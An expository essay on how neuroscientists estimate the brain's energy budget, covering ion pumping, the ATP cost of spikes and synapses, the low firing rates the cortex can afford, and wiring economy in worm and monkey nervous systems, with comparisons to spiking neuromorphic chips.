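# Brain energy budgets, efficient neural coding, and spiking chips

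## Neurons, energy and spiking chips: the basics

A nerve cell, or neuron, holds a small voltage across its outer membrane and sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes or action potentials, to other neurons. This signalling uses energy from ATP, the molecule that cells break down to power their work, and neuroscientists measure the energy use of neural activity in ATP molecules. An adult human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003, *Communication in Neuronal Networks*). Many neuroscientists think that this high energy use shaped the way neurons signal, favouring short connections and cells that rarely spike.

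To keep power use low, engineers also build spiking chips, processors whose units exchange pulses modelled on those of neurons and are inactive much of the time. Some philosophers and scientists hold that what matters to having a mind is living tissue's need for energy. This raises the question of whether a chip that resembles the brain in its sparse activity also shares anything that matters to having a mind. Answering it requires some physiology.

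### The resting neuron

The fluids inside and around a neuron contain ions, atoms that carry an electric charge. The two that matter most here are sodium and potassium, each with one positive charge. The fluid inside the cell has much more potassium and much less sodium than the fluid outside. Ions cannot cross the cell's fatty membrane on their own, but proteins in the membrane form pores called channels, and most types of channel let only certain ions through.

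At rest the membrane lets potassium through easily. Potassium therefore drifts outward, from where it is plentiful to where it is scarce, and every ion that leaves takes a positive charge with it. The inside turns negative, and the negative charge pulls potassium back. At one particular voltage the two tendencies cancel, and the Nernst equation gives that voltage:

$$E_K \approx 58\ \text{mV} \times \log_{10}\frac{[K]_{out}}{[K]_{in}}$$

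The square brackets mean concentration, mV means thousandths of a volt, and the factor 58 applies near room temperature. Byrne's *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials* uses the example of an invertebrate nerve fibre with twenty times as much potassium inside as outside, which puts the balance point at about −75 mV.

Real neurons mostly sit somewhat above their potassium balance point. Byrne gives −60 mV as a typical resting voltage, with a range from −80 to −40 depending on the type of cell. The discrepancy comes from sodium, which also gets through, though only just. To allow for it, physiologists use the Goldman-Hodgkin-Katz equation, which adds a sodium term to the top and the bottom of the fraction:

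$$V \approx 58\ \text{mV} \times \log_{10}\frac{[K]_{out} + \alpha [Na]_{out}}{[K]_{in} + \alpha [Na]_{in}}$$

Here α is the membrane's permeability to sodium divided by its permeability to potassium. When α is zero, the equation reduces to the Nernst equation. A value of 0.01 fits the measurements Byrne shows, so the membrane is a hundred times more permeable to potassium than to sodium.

Because of that one per cent, a neuron uses energy even at rest. At −60 mV neither ion is in equilibrium. Sodium leaks in, drawn by the negative interior and by its own lower concentration there, and potassium leaks out. Unopposed, this leak would slowly even out the concentrations, and the voltage would fade with them. The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the membrane, counters the leak. For each molecule of ATP it splits, it pushes three sodium ions out and brings two potassium ions in. *Balanced Excitatory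 and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency* uses this exchange to convert simulated currents into ATP.

The sodium pump uses one ATP to remove three sodium ions from a neuron, so any process that lets sodium in requires one ATP for every three ions that enter. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) use this ratio throughout *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. The ratio also applies to calcium, because a neuron can expel one calcium ion by letting in three sodium ions through an exchanger. The pump then uses one ATP to remove those three, so removing each calcium ion takes one ATP.

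### Spikes and synapses

A spike starts when something raises the membrane voltage to a threshold, which varies between cells. The University of Sussex's teaching text puts the threshold for the sodium channels involved at −55 mV, while Byrne's worked example puts the cell's threshold at about −45 mV. Once these voltage-sensitive channels open, sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which opens more of them, and the inside of the cell briefly becomes positive. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops back, often to a little below where it began. The whole event takes about a millisecond. Spikes get smaller when experimenters dilute the sodium outside the cell, which shows that they depend on it (Byrne, *Ionic Mechanisms and Action Potentials*).

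Spikes are all-or-nothing. Byrne compares them to a fuse, which either catches or doesn't, and burns no hotter when lit with a bigger flame. A stronger stimulus therefore produces more spikes, but each is the same size. H. K. Hartline's recordings from the optic nerve of the horseshoe crab show this. When he shone one-second flashes of light on the eye, very dim flashes had no effect on the nerve, while brighter ones set off a series of spikes. A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it produces per second.

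The spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, without weakening until it reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it opens calcium channels. The incoming calcium makes small packets called vesicles release a chemical transmitter, which crosses the gap and attaches to receptors on the receiving neuron. In the cortex the transmitter is usually glutamate. Its receptors open channels that let in sodium, and this synaptic current moves the receiving cell towards its own firing threshold. Other transmitters make the cell less likely to fire, commonly by letting in chloride. A typical cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses, according to Laughlin and Sejnowski, and whether it fires depends on the combined effect of their inputs.

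Sodium enters a neuron through synaptic receptors, during spikes, and as a leak at rest, and the pump has to remove all of it. Inhibition takes little energy by comparison. Howarth and colleagues leave chloride out of their calculations because restoring its balance takes under 1% of the energy needed for an equal change in sodium.

### Why a silent neuron still uses energy

Neurons use considerable energy even when they aren't firing. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that deep anaesthesia, which blocks neural signalling, only halves the brain's energy use.

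Part of the remainder is the sodium leak. Howarth and colleagues estimate that maintaining resting voltages uses 20% of signalling energy in the cerebral cortex, where "signalling" includes keeping the membrane ready to signal. The share depends heavily on the cell's shape. The granule cells of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, are tiny, receive about four excitatory inputs each, and have axons about 4.5 mm long. In the same model, they use 71% of their signalling energy to hold the resting voltage, mostly along the axon.

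Synapses also use energy when neurons are not firing. In *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden*, Pulido and Ryan (2021) blocked spikes in hippocampal neurons with a toxin, replaced their glucose with a sugar that cells cannot burn, and used a light-emitting reporter to track the ATP left in the axon terminals. In one set of experiments, it fell to about a third of its starting level within 25 minutes. Blocking the sodium-potassium pump had no measurable effect, but when the pump that loads vesicles with protons was blocked, 70% of the ATP was left after 25 minutes, against 46% in untreated terminals. The loss shrank from 54% to 30%, so this pump accounts for some 44% of the terminals' resting consumption. It has to keep running because of another leak. Vesicles need their store of protons to fill up with transmitter, but protons keep escaping through the protein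 that brings the transmitter in, and the pump has to replace them.

This result fits poorly with the granule-cell estimate. The model predicts that a resting axon uses a lot of energy to pump sodium, but the experiment found almost no such energy use at the axon's terminals. Neither result refutes the other, because the cells are of different types and one figure was calculated while the other was measured in a dish. Still, the size of the sodium leak in axons looks less certain than the budgets suggest.

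The brain also uses energy for upkeep. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, cite pump-blocking experiments in living animals which imply that about 45% of the brain's baseline energy is used for work other than signalling. To identify that work, they blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat hippocampus and measured the change in oxygen use. The slices used 25% less oxygen when a drug stopped the turnover, or continual breakdown and rebuilding, of actin, a protein that forms much of the cell's internal scaffolding. They used 22% less when another drug stopped the turnover of microtubules, the scaffolding's stiffer rods. Making membrane fats and proteins took about 18%, nearly all of it for the fats. These shares would be smaller in a waking brain, because the slices had almost no spontaneous activity, and with the sodium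 pump's 50% they add up to more than the total. Even so, the high ranking of scaffolding turnover was a surprise.

### Spiking chips, and what they share with neurons

A spiking chip is a processor with many small units that communicate by discrete events modelled on spikes. Each unit keeps a running value *v*, which represents the membrane voltage. When an event arrives on a connection, it adds that connection's weight to *v*. Between events *v* decays, imitating the membrane's leak. When *v* reaches a threshold, the unit sends out an event and resets. A common rule for one time step is $v \leftarrow \lambda v + \sum_i w_i s_i$, where $\lambda$ is a little below 1, $w_i$ is the weight of connection *i*, and $s_i$ is 1 if an event has just arrived on it and 0 if not. In many digital designs an event is only a short message with the sender's address. Some analog designs use a real voltage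 for *v*. Event-driven operation saves power because the chip works mainly when a signal arrives, instead of updating every unit at every step.

Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at one angle in one small patch of the scene. Usually there is no such edge, and the neuron is silent or nearly so. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that the energy supply of the cortex can support an average of about five spikes per neuron per second in a rat, and fewer than one in a human. If each spike lasts a millisecond, even a rat neuron firing at that average rate spikes only 0.5% of the time. A unit on a spiking chip connected to a camera can have weights that make it respond to the same edge. It too is silent most of the time, because the chip's designers wanted the device to run on very little power.

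A neuron and a unit on a spiking chip signal in much the same way. Both add up inputs and fire at a threshold, and a list of the unit's event times could look much like a list of the neuron's. Each uses less energy when it fires less often, but still uses some at rest. On the chip, this is because transistors leak current whenever the power is on.

When a chip loses power, its unit stops but the transistors are unchanged, and an engineer can reload the weights if the memory has lost them. Brain tissue has no such off state and "strictly depends" on a continuous supply of oxygen and glucose, according to *Dysregulation of Astrocyte Ion Homeostasis and Its Relevance for Stroke-Induced Brain Damage*. In earlier work, Pulido and Ryan found that axon terminals stop recycling their vesicles within minutes of losing fuel. Without ATP, the pump stops and the sodium gradient runs down. The exchanger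 that normally expels calcium can then run backwards, letting calcium accumulate in the cell. When Engl and colleagues blocked the pump with a drug, their slices did not recover and no longer responded to glutamate, but slices in which they had temporarily halted the scaffolding's turnover did recover.

How much this difference matters depends on what one takes a mind to be. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is, whatever material fills that role. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn causes distress and efforts to make it stop, and anything with a state that plays this role is in pain. A metabolic view is any view that a mind, or consciousness, requires metabolism or something only metabolism provides. Metabolism here means the chemical turnover by which an organism takes in matter and energy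 and uses them to maintain itself.

Low energy use is easily confused with metabolic dependence, which is a system's need to keep processing matter and energy to go on existing as the thing it is. A quartz watch uses very little energy, but it can lie in a drawer with a flat battery and start again with a new one. A blue whale uses an enormous amount and dies if it goes too long without food. A data centre also uses an enormous amount, but it survives a power cut. The brain's energy use is low only by some standards, since gram for gram it is comparable to that of heart muscle.

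A low firing rate is relevant to the first claim because it may be a sign of an energy constraint, a limit on available energy that rules out some designs or behaviours. Both evolution and engineers can work under such a limit. A low firing rate is not, by itself, evidence for or against the second claim. If engineers halved a chip's power budget, the chip might fire less, but losing power would be no more likely to destroy it.

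## How the brain's energy budget is calculated

An energy budget is an itemised estimate of how much energy each process in brain tissue uses. Neuroscientists build it mostly by counting the ions that cross the membrane during one spike or synaptic event, converting that count to ATP, and multiplying by the number of cells and how often they fire. They then check the sum against the tissue's measured fuel intake, which gives the total energy use but doesn't show where the energy goes.

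### Measuring the total

The brain makes up only about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy. In early childhood, its share of that energy can reach half. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and puts the brain's power use at about 17 watts.

Almost all of the brain's fuel is glucose, which researchers can track with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactively labelled molecule similar to glucose. Cells take it up as they would glucose but can't break it down past an early step, so it builds up where cells take in glucose fastest. The scan therefore measures glucose uptake, but not how much ATP the cells make or what they use it for.

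Converting the brain's glucose use into an ATP budget requires assumptions. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, start with 17.0 watts of glucose. According to the summary of their audit in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), about 11% of that is not oxidised, 8.89 watts become heat, and 6.19 watts remain as ATP. The grey matter of the cortex, which holds its cell bodies and synapses, gets 3.09 of those watts. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses other glucose measurements, assumes 32 ATP per glucose molecule and 0.4 electronvolts of usable energy per ATP, and arrives at 9.6 watts for the whole brain and 4.4 for the cortex. The larger estimates are about one and a half times the smaller ones, a difference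 that arises before the ATP is divided among the brain's processes.

In animals, experimenters can observe ATP more directly. *Energy paradox in REM sleep* used fluorescence imaging through the intact skulls of live mice to track ATP levels in neurons and in astrocytes, the star-shaped support cells around them. But ATP levels alone don't show how fast cells use ATP, because the level can hold steady when consumption doubles if production doubles too.

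### Counting the ions

Most later work builds on an energy budget for the grey matter of rodents. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) assembled it in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, using published measurements of cell shapes, channel currents and firing rates.

A membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and changing its voltage means moving a definite amount of charge across it. In rodent cortex a typical axon, with all its branches, runs for about 4 cm through grey matter and is 0.3 micrometres thick. During a spike its voltage swings by about 100 mV. The charge needed is the capacitance per unit of area (*C*, 1 microfarad per square centimetre) times the area of the axon (its circumference π*d* times its length *L*) times the change in voltage:

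$$Q = C \times \pi d L \times \Delta V \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-11}\ \text{coulombs}$$

That is the charge on 236 million sodium ions. The cell body needs another 12 million and the dendrites, the branches that receive inputs, need 39 million, so each spike requires at least 288 million ions.

Real spikes let in more sodium than the minimum. If potassium channels open before the sodium channels have shut, potassium leaving the cell offsets some of the incoming positive charge, and extra sodium has to enter to make up for it. Attwell and Laughlin therefore multiplied their minimum by four, a factor Alan Hodgkin had estimated in 1975 for the squid giant axon. Pumping the sodium back out takes one ATP molecule for every three ions, so a spike uses 384 million ATP molecules.

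The spike also uses energy at the synapses. One vesicle holds about 4,000 molecules of glutamate, which open receptors on the receiving cell. Pumping out the sodium and calcium that enter through these receptors takes about 137,000 ATP. Chemical signalling inside the receiving cell adds perhaps 3,000. Collecting the glutamate, processing it and repacking it takes 11,000, and expelling the calcium that triggered the release takes 12,000. The total is 164,000 ATP per vesicle. A neuron in rodent cortex has about 8,000 output synapses, but a spike often fails to release a vesicle at a synapse. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that one synapse in four releases a vesicle, so a spike releases 2,000 vesicles and uses 328 million ATP at the synapses.

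The last item is rest. The leakier a membrane, the harder its pump works, and electrical recordings show how leaky a cell is. From such recordings Attwell and Laughlin calculated 342 million ATP per second for a neuron and 102 million for the glial (support) cell that goes with it. The whole budget then fits on one line:

$$P = R + f\,(A + n\,p\,V)$$

Here *P* is the ATP used per neuron per second, *R* is the resting cost (4.44 × 10⁸), *f* is the firing rate, *A* is the cost of the spike (3.84 × 10⁸), *n* is the number of output synapses, *p* is the chance that a synapse releases a vesicle, and *V* is the cost per vesicle. At four spikes per second, *P* is 3.29 billion ATP per second. Spikes use 47% of this, the effects of glutamate on receiving cells 34%, resting potentials 13%, and glutamate recycling 3%. Most of the remaining 3% is for the calcium that enters before release.

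Some inputs to this sum are much more certain than others. The diameter of an axon and the exchange ratio of the pump are measurements, but the firing rate is closer to a choice. Average rates for groups of cortical neurons in freely moving rats ranged from 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. Attwell and Laughlin used 4, while noting that recordings tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. The size of the current at a cortical synapse is the least certain input. Published values varied more than tenfold, so Attwell and Laughlin used a figure based mostly on synapses elsewhere in the brain.

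To check the sum, Attwell and Laughlin multiplied it by the density of neurons, which gave 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. They added 10 for upkeep. The total of 40 is in the middle of the range of 33 to 50 estimated from glucose measurements in rat grey matter.

### A cheaper spike

The fourfold allowance was too high for mammals. In 2009 Alle, Roth and Geiger found that the sodium and potassium currents in mossy fibres, a kind of axon in the hippocampus, overlap far less than in the squid, so sodium entry was only about 1.3 times the minimum. In the same year, Carter and Bean found that it was 1.24 times the minimum in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Howarth and colleagues used Carter and Bean's figure to revise the cortical budget, and applied the mossy-fibre figure to similar fibres in the cerebellum.

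Replacing 4 with 1.24 in the formula above reproduces the cortical revision. This lowers *A* from 384 million to about 119 million ATP and leaves the other terms unchanged. Spikes' share of signalling energy falls from 47% to 21%. The share for postsynaptic receptors rises from 34% to 50%, and that for resting potentials from 13% to 20%, only because the total is smaller. Transmitter release accounts for 5% and recycling for 4%.

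*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* instead attributes the 2001 budget's ranking of spikes above synapses to an assumed release probability that was too low. If half of the synapses respond to a spike instead of a quarter, the energy they use per spike doubles to 656 million ATP, which exceeds even the old estimate for the spike itself. Both corrections raise the synapses' share, so the new ranking holds whichever explanation one prefers.

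They have opposite effects on the total, though. Howarth and colleagues assume less energy per spike, include an allowance for upkeep, and get a total of 27.2 micromoles per gram per minute, which is below the measured range. They suspect that their allowance for upkeep is too low. Yet raising it to the 10 micromoles that Attwell and Laughlin allowed would bring the total to only about 30. Doubling the release probability as well would bring it to about 42, well within the range. The older budget matched the measurements even though it overestimated the energy per spike by a factor of more than three. A correct total is evidently weak evidence that the items are correct, because an error in one can offset an error in another.

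The density of mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, is a separate check, but it doesn't settle the matter either. In visual cortex, 62% of mitochondria are in dendrites. The 2001 budget assigned 53% of energy use to dendrites and cell bodies, and the revised shares would assign them about 69%.

Comparing budgets also requires checking what each percentage is a share of. Some papers give shares of signalling energy and others give shares of all energy, and they differ on whether holding the resting potential counts as signalling. The table shows four versions side by side, with all synaptic items added together. The budget from Jamadar and colleagues is newer and covers human grey matter. Its items add up to 101% because of rounding.

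| Process | Attwell and Laughlin, rodent, % of signalling | Howarth and colleagues, rodent, % of signalling | Howarth and colleagues, rodent, % of total | Jamadar and colleagues, human, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47 | 21 | 16 | 9 |
| Synapses | 40 | 59 | 44 | 61 |
| Resting potentials | 13 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Upkeep | not counted | not counted | 25 | 11 |

Researchers still use the shares in the third column. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* applies them to a simulated network of spiking neurons, combining upkeep and rest into a single 40% share. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, also accepts that the classic budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, and adds that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles.

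All these shares depend on the assumed firing rate and on the tissue. At 1.5 spikes per second, the bottom of the range for rats, resting potentials take about 40% of signalling energy under the revised formula, instead of 20%. In the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues assign 54% of signalling energy to resting potentials and only 22% to postsynaptic receptors, mainly because its tiny granule cells are so numerous. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment* reports that the measured energy use of a spike also varies with the type of neuron and even with the part of the cell.

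### What the human cortex can afford

The rodent calculation starts with a firing rate and yields total energy use. Working backwards from a measured total gives the firing rate that the energy would support. Lennie (2003) did this in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* for the human neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex.

Lennie first estimated how much energy the neocortex has available. The neocortex covers about 190,000 square millimetres and is 2.5 mm thick, so it weighs about 475 grams. Scans indicate that it consumes 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule, it uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute. (At 0.4 electronvolts per ATP, that is about 3.6 watts, between the two estimates for the cortex given earlier.) Experiments with drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump suggest that the pump accounts for about half of the brain's energy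 use, so Lennie allotted it 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP a minute.

Most of the pump's share of the energy goes to maintaining resting potentials. Human neurons have more membrane than rat neurons, so Lennie scaled up the rat figures by surface area, to 860 million ATP per second for a neuron and 310 million for an astrocyte. Maintaining resting potentials across the neocortex takes 1.3 × 10²¹ ATP per minute, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute for pumping out the ions that spikes let in.

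Next came the price of a spike. Lennie estimated that a human cortical neuron makes 17,500 synaptic contacts and has 100 mm of axon within the grey matter, two and a half times the rodent length. He assumed that half the synapses respond. On these figures each spike costs 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP, over three times as much as in the rat, and 2.2 × 10⁹ of that is for pumping ions. With 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 60 seconds in a minute, the sustainable rate is

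$$\frac{3.9 \times 10^{20}}{60 \times 1.9 \times 10^{10} \times 2.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.16\ \text{spikes per neuron per second}$$

or one spike every six seconds. For comparison, Attwell and Laughlin had suggested from recordings that neurons in primates might average nine per second.

The result is an average over all neurons, and Lennie did not observe it. He inferred it from what is left after subtracting one large number from another of similar size, and remainders of that kind are sensitive to small errors. His supplement tests the assumptions separately:

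| Assumption changed | Sustainable rate (spikes per neuron per second) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Glucose use 0.60 instead of 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Pump takes 60% of energy instead of 50% | 0.30 |
| Pump takes 40% | 0.02 |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker | 0.26 |
| 80% of synapses fail instead of 50% | 0.24 |
| 20% of synapses fail | 0.12 |
| Half as many neurons per unit of volume | 0.23 |
| All axons within the cortex insulated | 0.18 |

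The estimated firing rate depends most on two assumptions about the energy supply, namely how much glucose the cortex uses and how much of the energy goes to the pump. Moving the pump's share from 40% to 60%, the range in the literature Lennie used, changes the estimate fifteenfold. Lennie writes that no single uncertainty has a large effect. That is less fair as a description of the estimate itself than as an answer to whether human neurons could average several spikes per second, since none of these changes brings the rate anywhere near that.

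Lennie also combined several assumptions that all favour a higher rate. If synapses respond only a quarter of the time, a quarter of the axons are insulated, fibres are 25% thicker, glucose use is 0.50 and the pump share is 60%, the sustainable rate rises to 0.94.

Lennie scaled his estimate of the energy per spike from Attwell and Laughlin's, so it includes the squid factor of 4. Correcting the factor changes his result less than one might expect, because even with the factor of 4, postsynaptic currents made up 52% of the energy per spike and travel along the axon 33%. (*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* lists Lennie among those who ranked spikes above synapses, but his own breakdown ranks synapses higher.) With 1.24 in place of 4 and everything else unchanged, the rate comes to about 0.22. However, Jamadar and colleagues quote a newer estimate of 1.58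 × 10⁹ ATP per spike for synaptic transmission, where Lennie had 1.2 × 10⁹ for the postsynaptic currents. Using that figure as well brings the rate back down to about 0.18.

The pump's share is a more serious worry. Lennie assumed that the pump uses 50% of the energy, in line with measurements on whole brains and slices. But Howarth and colleagues, following Attwell and Laughlin, attribute 75% of the energy in rodent grey matter to signalling and resting potentials together, and nearly all of that goes through the pump. If 75% also held for human grey matter, Lennie's method would yield about 0.5 spikes per second, or 0.7 with the lower-energy spike. An error in resting energy use would matter almost as much, since reducing it by a quarter would nearly double the original 0.16 spikes per second. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the average stays below one spike per second under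 all of these changes.

Lennie also calculated how much energy higher firing rates would use. At 1.6 spikes per second, ten times his estimate, the neocortex would use more than twice as much energy as it does now. At 1.8 spikes per second it would use more than the whole brain does now, and at 13 more than the whole body does.

### Computation and communication

All the budgets described so far sort energy by cellular process. Levy and Calvert instead sorted it by what it is used for. *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, calls this a functional accounting, concerned with modes of information processing.

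In their scheme, computation is the combining of synaptic inputs on a neuron's way to firing, and communication is the spikes and other processes that carry the result to other cells. For the human cortex they assign 0.1 watts of ATP to computation and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication, hence the 35-fold ratio in their title. The communication figure is higher than the same audit's total of 3.09 watts for cortical grey matter, so it must include some of the energy used by the white matter, the bundles of long axons that link distant regions.

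In April 2020, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. A later draft, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives the current values. The size of the revision within a year suggests that the ratio is a rough estimate.

A tenth of a watt for computation is also hard to reconcile with the cellular budgets. It is about 3% of the energy used by cortical grey matter, whereas Howarth and colleagues attribute half of all signalling energy to postsynaptic receptors. A neuron combines its inputs through the currents in those receptors. Both results can be right only if most of the postsynaptic energy counts as something other than computation, or if the currents are much smaller than Attwell and Laughlin supposed. The second explanation is plausible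 because their value for cortical synapses was so uncertain.

Levy and Calvert separated the energy used for computation from the energy used for communication to predict how many synapses a neuron should have. They defined a measure of the information a neuron gains per joule and found that about 2,000 successful inputs per spike maximises it, close to the 2,500 they derived from anatomical and physiological data. Communication affects the optimum because every spike uses energy for it, however few inputs the neuron has combined beforehand. This match supports the scheme more than the ratio of communication to computation does, though it too depends on counting only the combination of inputs as computation.

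### Energy for upkeep

Estimates of the share of the brain's energy used for work other than signalling range from about a tenth to a half. *Non-signalling energy use in the brain* (Engl and Attwell, 2015) puts it at just under half, and a study reported in Scientific American put it at a third. *Cortical energy demands of signaling and nonsignaling components in brain are conserved* (Hyder, Rothman and Bennett, 2013) compared rats and humans at several levels of activity and found that the share stayed at about a fifth. The human budget in the table above puts it at 11%.

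Estimates of upkeep's share of the energy budget vary partly because some cover the whole brain and others only grey matter. With the pump blocked, the whole brain still uses roughly 10 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for upkeep. That is half of the whole brain's normal 21, but only a quarter of the 40 that Attwell and Laughlin calculated for grey matter. Comparing the same 10 micromoles with both totals requires grey and white matter to need equal upkeep, which Attwell and Laughlin assumed but did not test.

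The components of the upkeep are less clear than its size. In 2001, the known components accounted for little of it. Making proteins used about 2% of the brain's ATP and replacing membrane fats perhaps 5%, and nobody had a figure for transporting materials along axons. Slice experiments by Engl and colleagues have since shown that maintaining the cell's scaffolding is also part of the upkeep, but they don't give a percentage that applies to an active adult brain.

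Nerve terminals are also hard to classify, because some of the energy they use at rest, such as the energy needed to offset the proton leak that Pulido and Ryan measured, is only loosely part of signalling. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that this leak would add only 3% to the energy used per vesicle released, and left it out of their budget. Pulido and Ryan's figure of 44% does not directly conflict with that estimate, because it is a share of a silent terminal's consumption, not of the energy used for transmission. Still, a budget that counts vesicles' energy use only when they release transmitter will miss the energy they use at rest. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* now lists resting vesicle pools as a major source of basal consumption. No one has yet shown what share of the whole brain's energy the leak accounts for.

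### Mental effort

Concentrating on a task barely changes the brain's total energy consumption, as Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues observed more than fifty years ago. Jamadar and colleagues put the extra glucose for goal-directed thinking at about 5%, which is less than one watt on a base of 17 watts. *The restless brain* says that the increase is often smaller.

Local changes can be much bigger. Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about half when people went from darkness or closed eyes to viewing a flickering pattern. Such increases have much less effect on the brain's total consumption, because most regions are not involved in the task and some become less active. Jamadar and colleagues describe consumption rising in the regions a task uses while it falls in the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when a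 person is not doing anything in particular.

In Lennie's budget, processes tied to spiking account for only 13% of the energy the neocortex uses, but this doesn't mean that each spike takes little energy. A small change in total consumption can accompany a large change in activity. If consumption rose by 5% and all of the increase went to spikes and their synaptic effects, firing would go up by more than a third. The scans can't show how much of the increase goes to spikes because they record glucose uptake, and a rise in upkeep or in ATP production for some other purpose would look the same.

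## Wiring economy: the cost of connections

Several items in the energy budget grow with the length of a neuron's fibres. A longer axon needs more sodium to carry a spike, leaks more sodium at rest, and has more membrane and scaffolding to renew. Wiring economy is the tendency of nervous systems to keep the total cost of their connections low. Researchers can test for it by comparing a real nervous system's layout with other possible layouts, but it is harder to find out whether energy is the reason for it.

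### What a connection costs

The wiring cost of a network is a sum over its connections:

$$C = \sum_{(i,j)} c(\ell_{ij})$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the length of the fibre that joins neurons *i* and *j*, and *c* is a function that rises with length. In the simplest version *c* is the length itself, which stands in for the material needed to build the fibre, the space it occupies, the signal delay it causes, and the energy it uses to carry spikes and maintain itself.

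Maintaining an axon includes transporting supplies along it. Motor proteins carry them in steps of 8 nanometres and use one ATP per step. *The Axon-Myelin Unit in Development and Degenerative Disease* puts the minimum for moving one vesicle from the cell body to the far end of a metre-long axon at 125 million ATP. At the density used in that review, two moving packages per 10 micrometres, transport takes just under a million ATP per second for each centimetre of axon. Countering the sodium leak takes far more. *The Energetics of CNS White Matter* (Harris and Attwell, 2012) assumes a membrane resistance which implies that the sodium pump uses nearly 90 million ATP per second to hold a centimetre of thin, unmyelinated axon at its resting potential.

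The total length of wire depends on how the neurons are arranged. For example, if four neurons sit in a row, one unit apart, with links 1–2, 3–4 and 1–4, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives link lengths of 1, 1 and 3, for a total of 5. In the order 2, 1, 4, 3, every linked pair is adjacent and the total is 3. The connections are the same in both layouts, so the number of steps a signal takes between any two neurons does not change. Finding the positions that use the least wire for a fixed set of connections is called component placement optimisation.

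Chklovskii (2004), in *Exact Solution for the Optimal Neuronal Layout Problem*, argues that wiring cost may grow as the square of length rather than in proportion to it, which would make the toy totals 11 and 3. Delay is one reason cost might grow faster than length. In insulated axons, signal speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so a fibre twice as long must be twice as thick to deliver a signal in the same time, and it then fills eight times the volume.

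Squared costs also make the problem much easier to solve. Each neuron's best position is then the average of the positions of the neurons it connects to, as if springs joined them. Parts of the network must stay fixed, or the springs would pull everything to a single point.

### Worms, monkeys and the shortest layout

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a favourite test case because it has only 302 neurons and anatomists have mapped their connections. The neurons form 11 clusters called ganglia, which have about 40 million possible orders, few enough for an exhaustive computer search. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite such a search, which found that the worm's own arrangement uses the least wire.

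Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, calculated the layout of 279 *C. elegans* neurons that would minimize wiring cost. Most of the calculated positions were close to the real ones. The paper attributes the large mismatches to the way growing axons find their targets and to the special role of command neurons. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* reports that Chen and colleagues considered only positions along the worm's length and that, of the distance functions they tried, squared distance gave the closest match. Because they had not fixed the cost function beforehand, the match is weaker evidence for wiring economy.

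In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) reported that rearranging the components of worm and monkey nervous systems could greatly shorten their wiring. They used 277 worm neurons and 95 areas of the macaque cortex, and measured each connection as a straight line. Their program repeatedly picked three components at random, rotated the three among their positions and recalculated the total length. Early on, it accepted some changes that lengthened the wiring, to avoid getting stuck in a mediocre layout. Later, it accepted mostly changes that shortened it.

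| Network | Wiring length saved |
|---|---|
| Macaque cortex, 95 areas | 32% |
| Macaque cortex, exchanging only areas of similar size | 12.5% |
| Macaque prefrontal cortex, 18 areas | 10% |
| Worm, 277 neurons | 48% |
| Worm, 131 neurons in the head | 49% |

The size restriction matters because cortical areas differ greatly in size. The primary visual area covers about 1,200 square millimetres and some others only about 50, so exchanging them would also displace their neighbours. The 12.5% figure is therefore a fairer estimate of the room for improvement in the macaque's layout, although the restriction excluded 96% of possible exchanges and may have ruled out some feasible ones.

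These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they appear to. Kaiser and Hilgetag also confirmed that the placement of 11 prefrontal areas from an older study was optimal. Small sets of closely linked components offer few chances to save wire, and treating a whole ganglion as one component hides any wasted wire inside it. The findings of Chen and colleagues can be reconciled too, because nearly half of Kaiser and Hilgetag's worm neurons are in the head. A neuron could move within the head and shorten its connections considerably while staying close to its real position on the scale of the whole worm.

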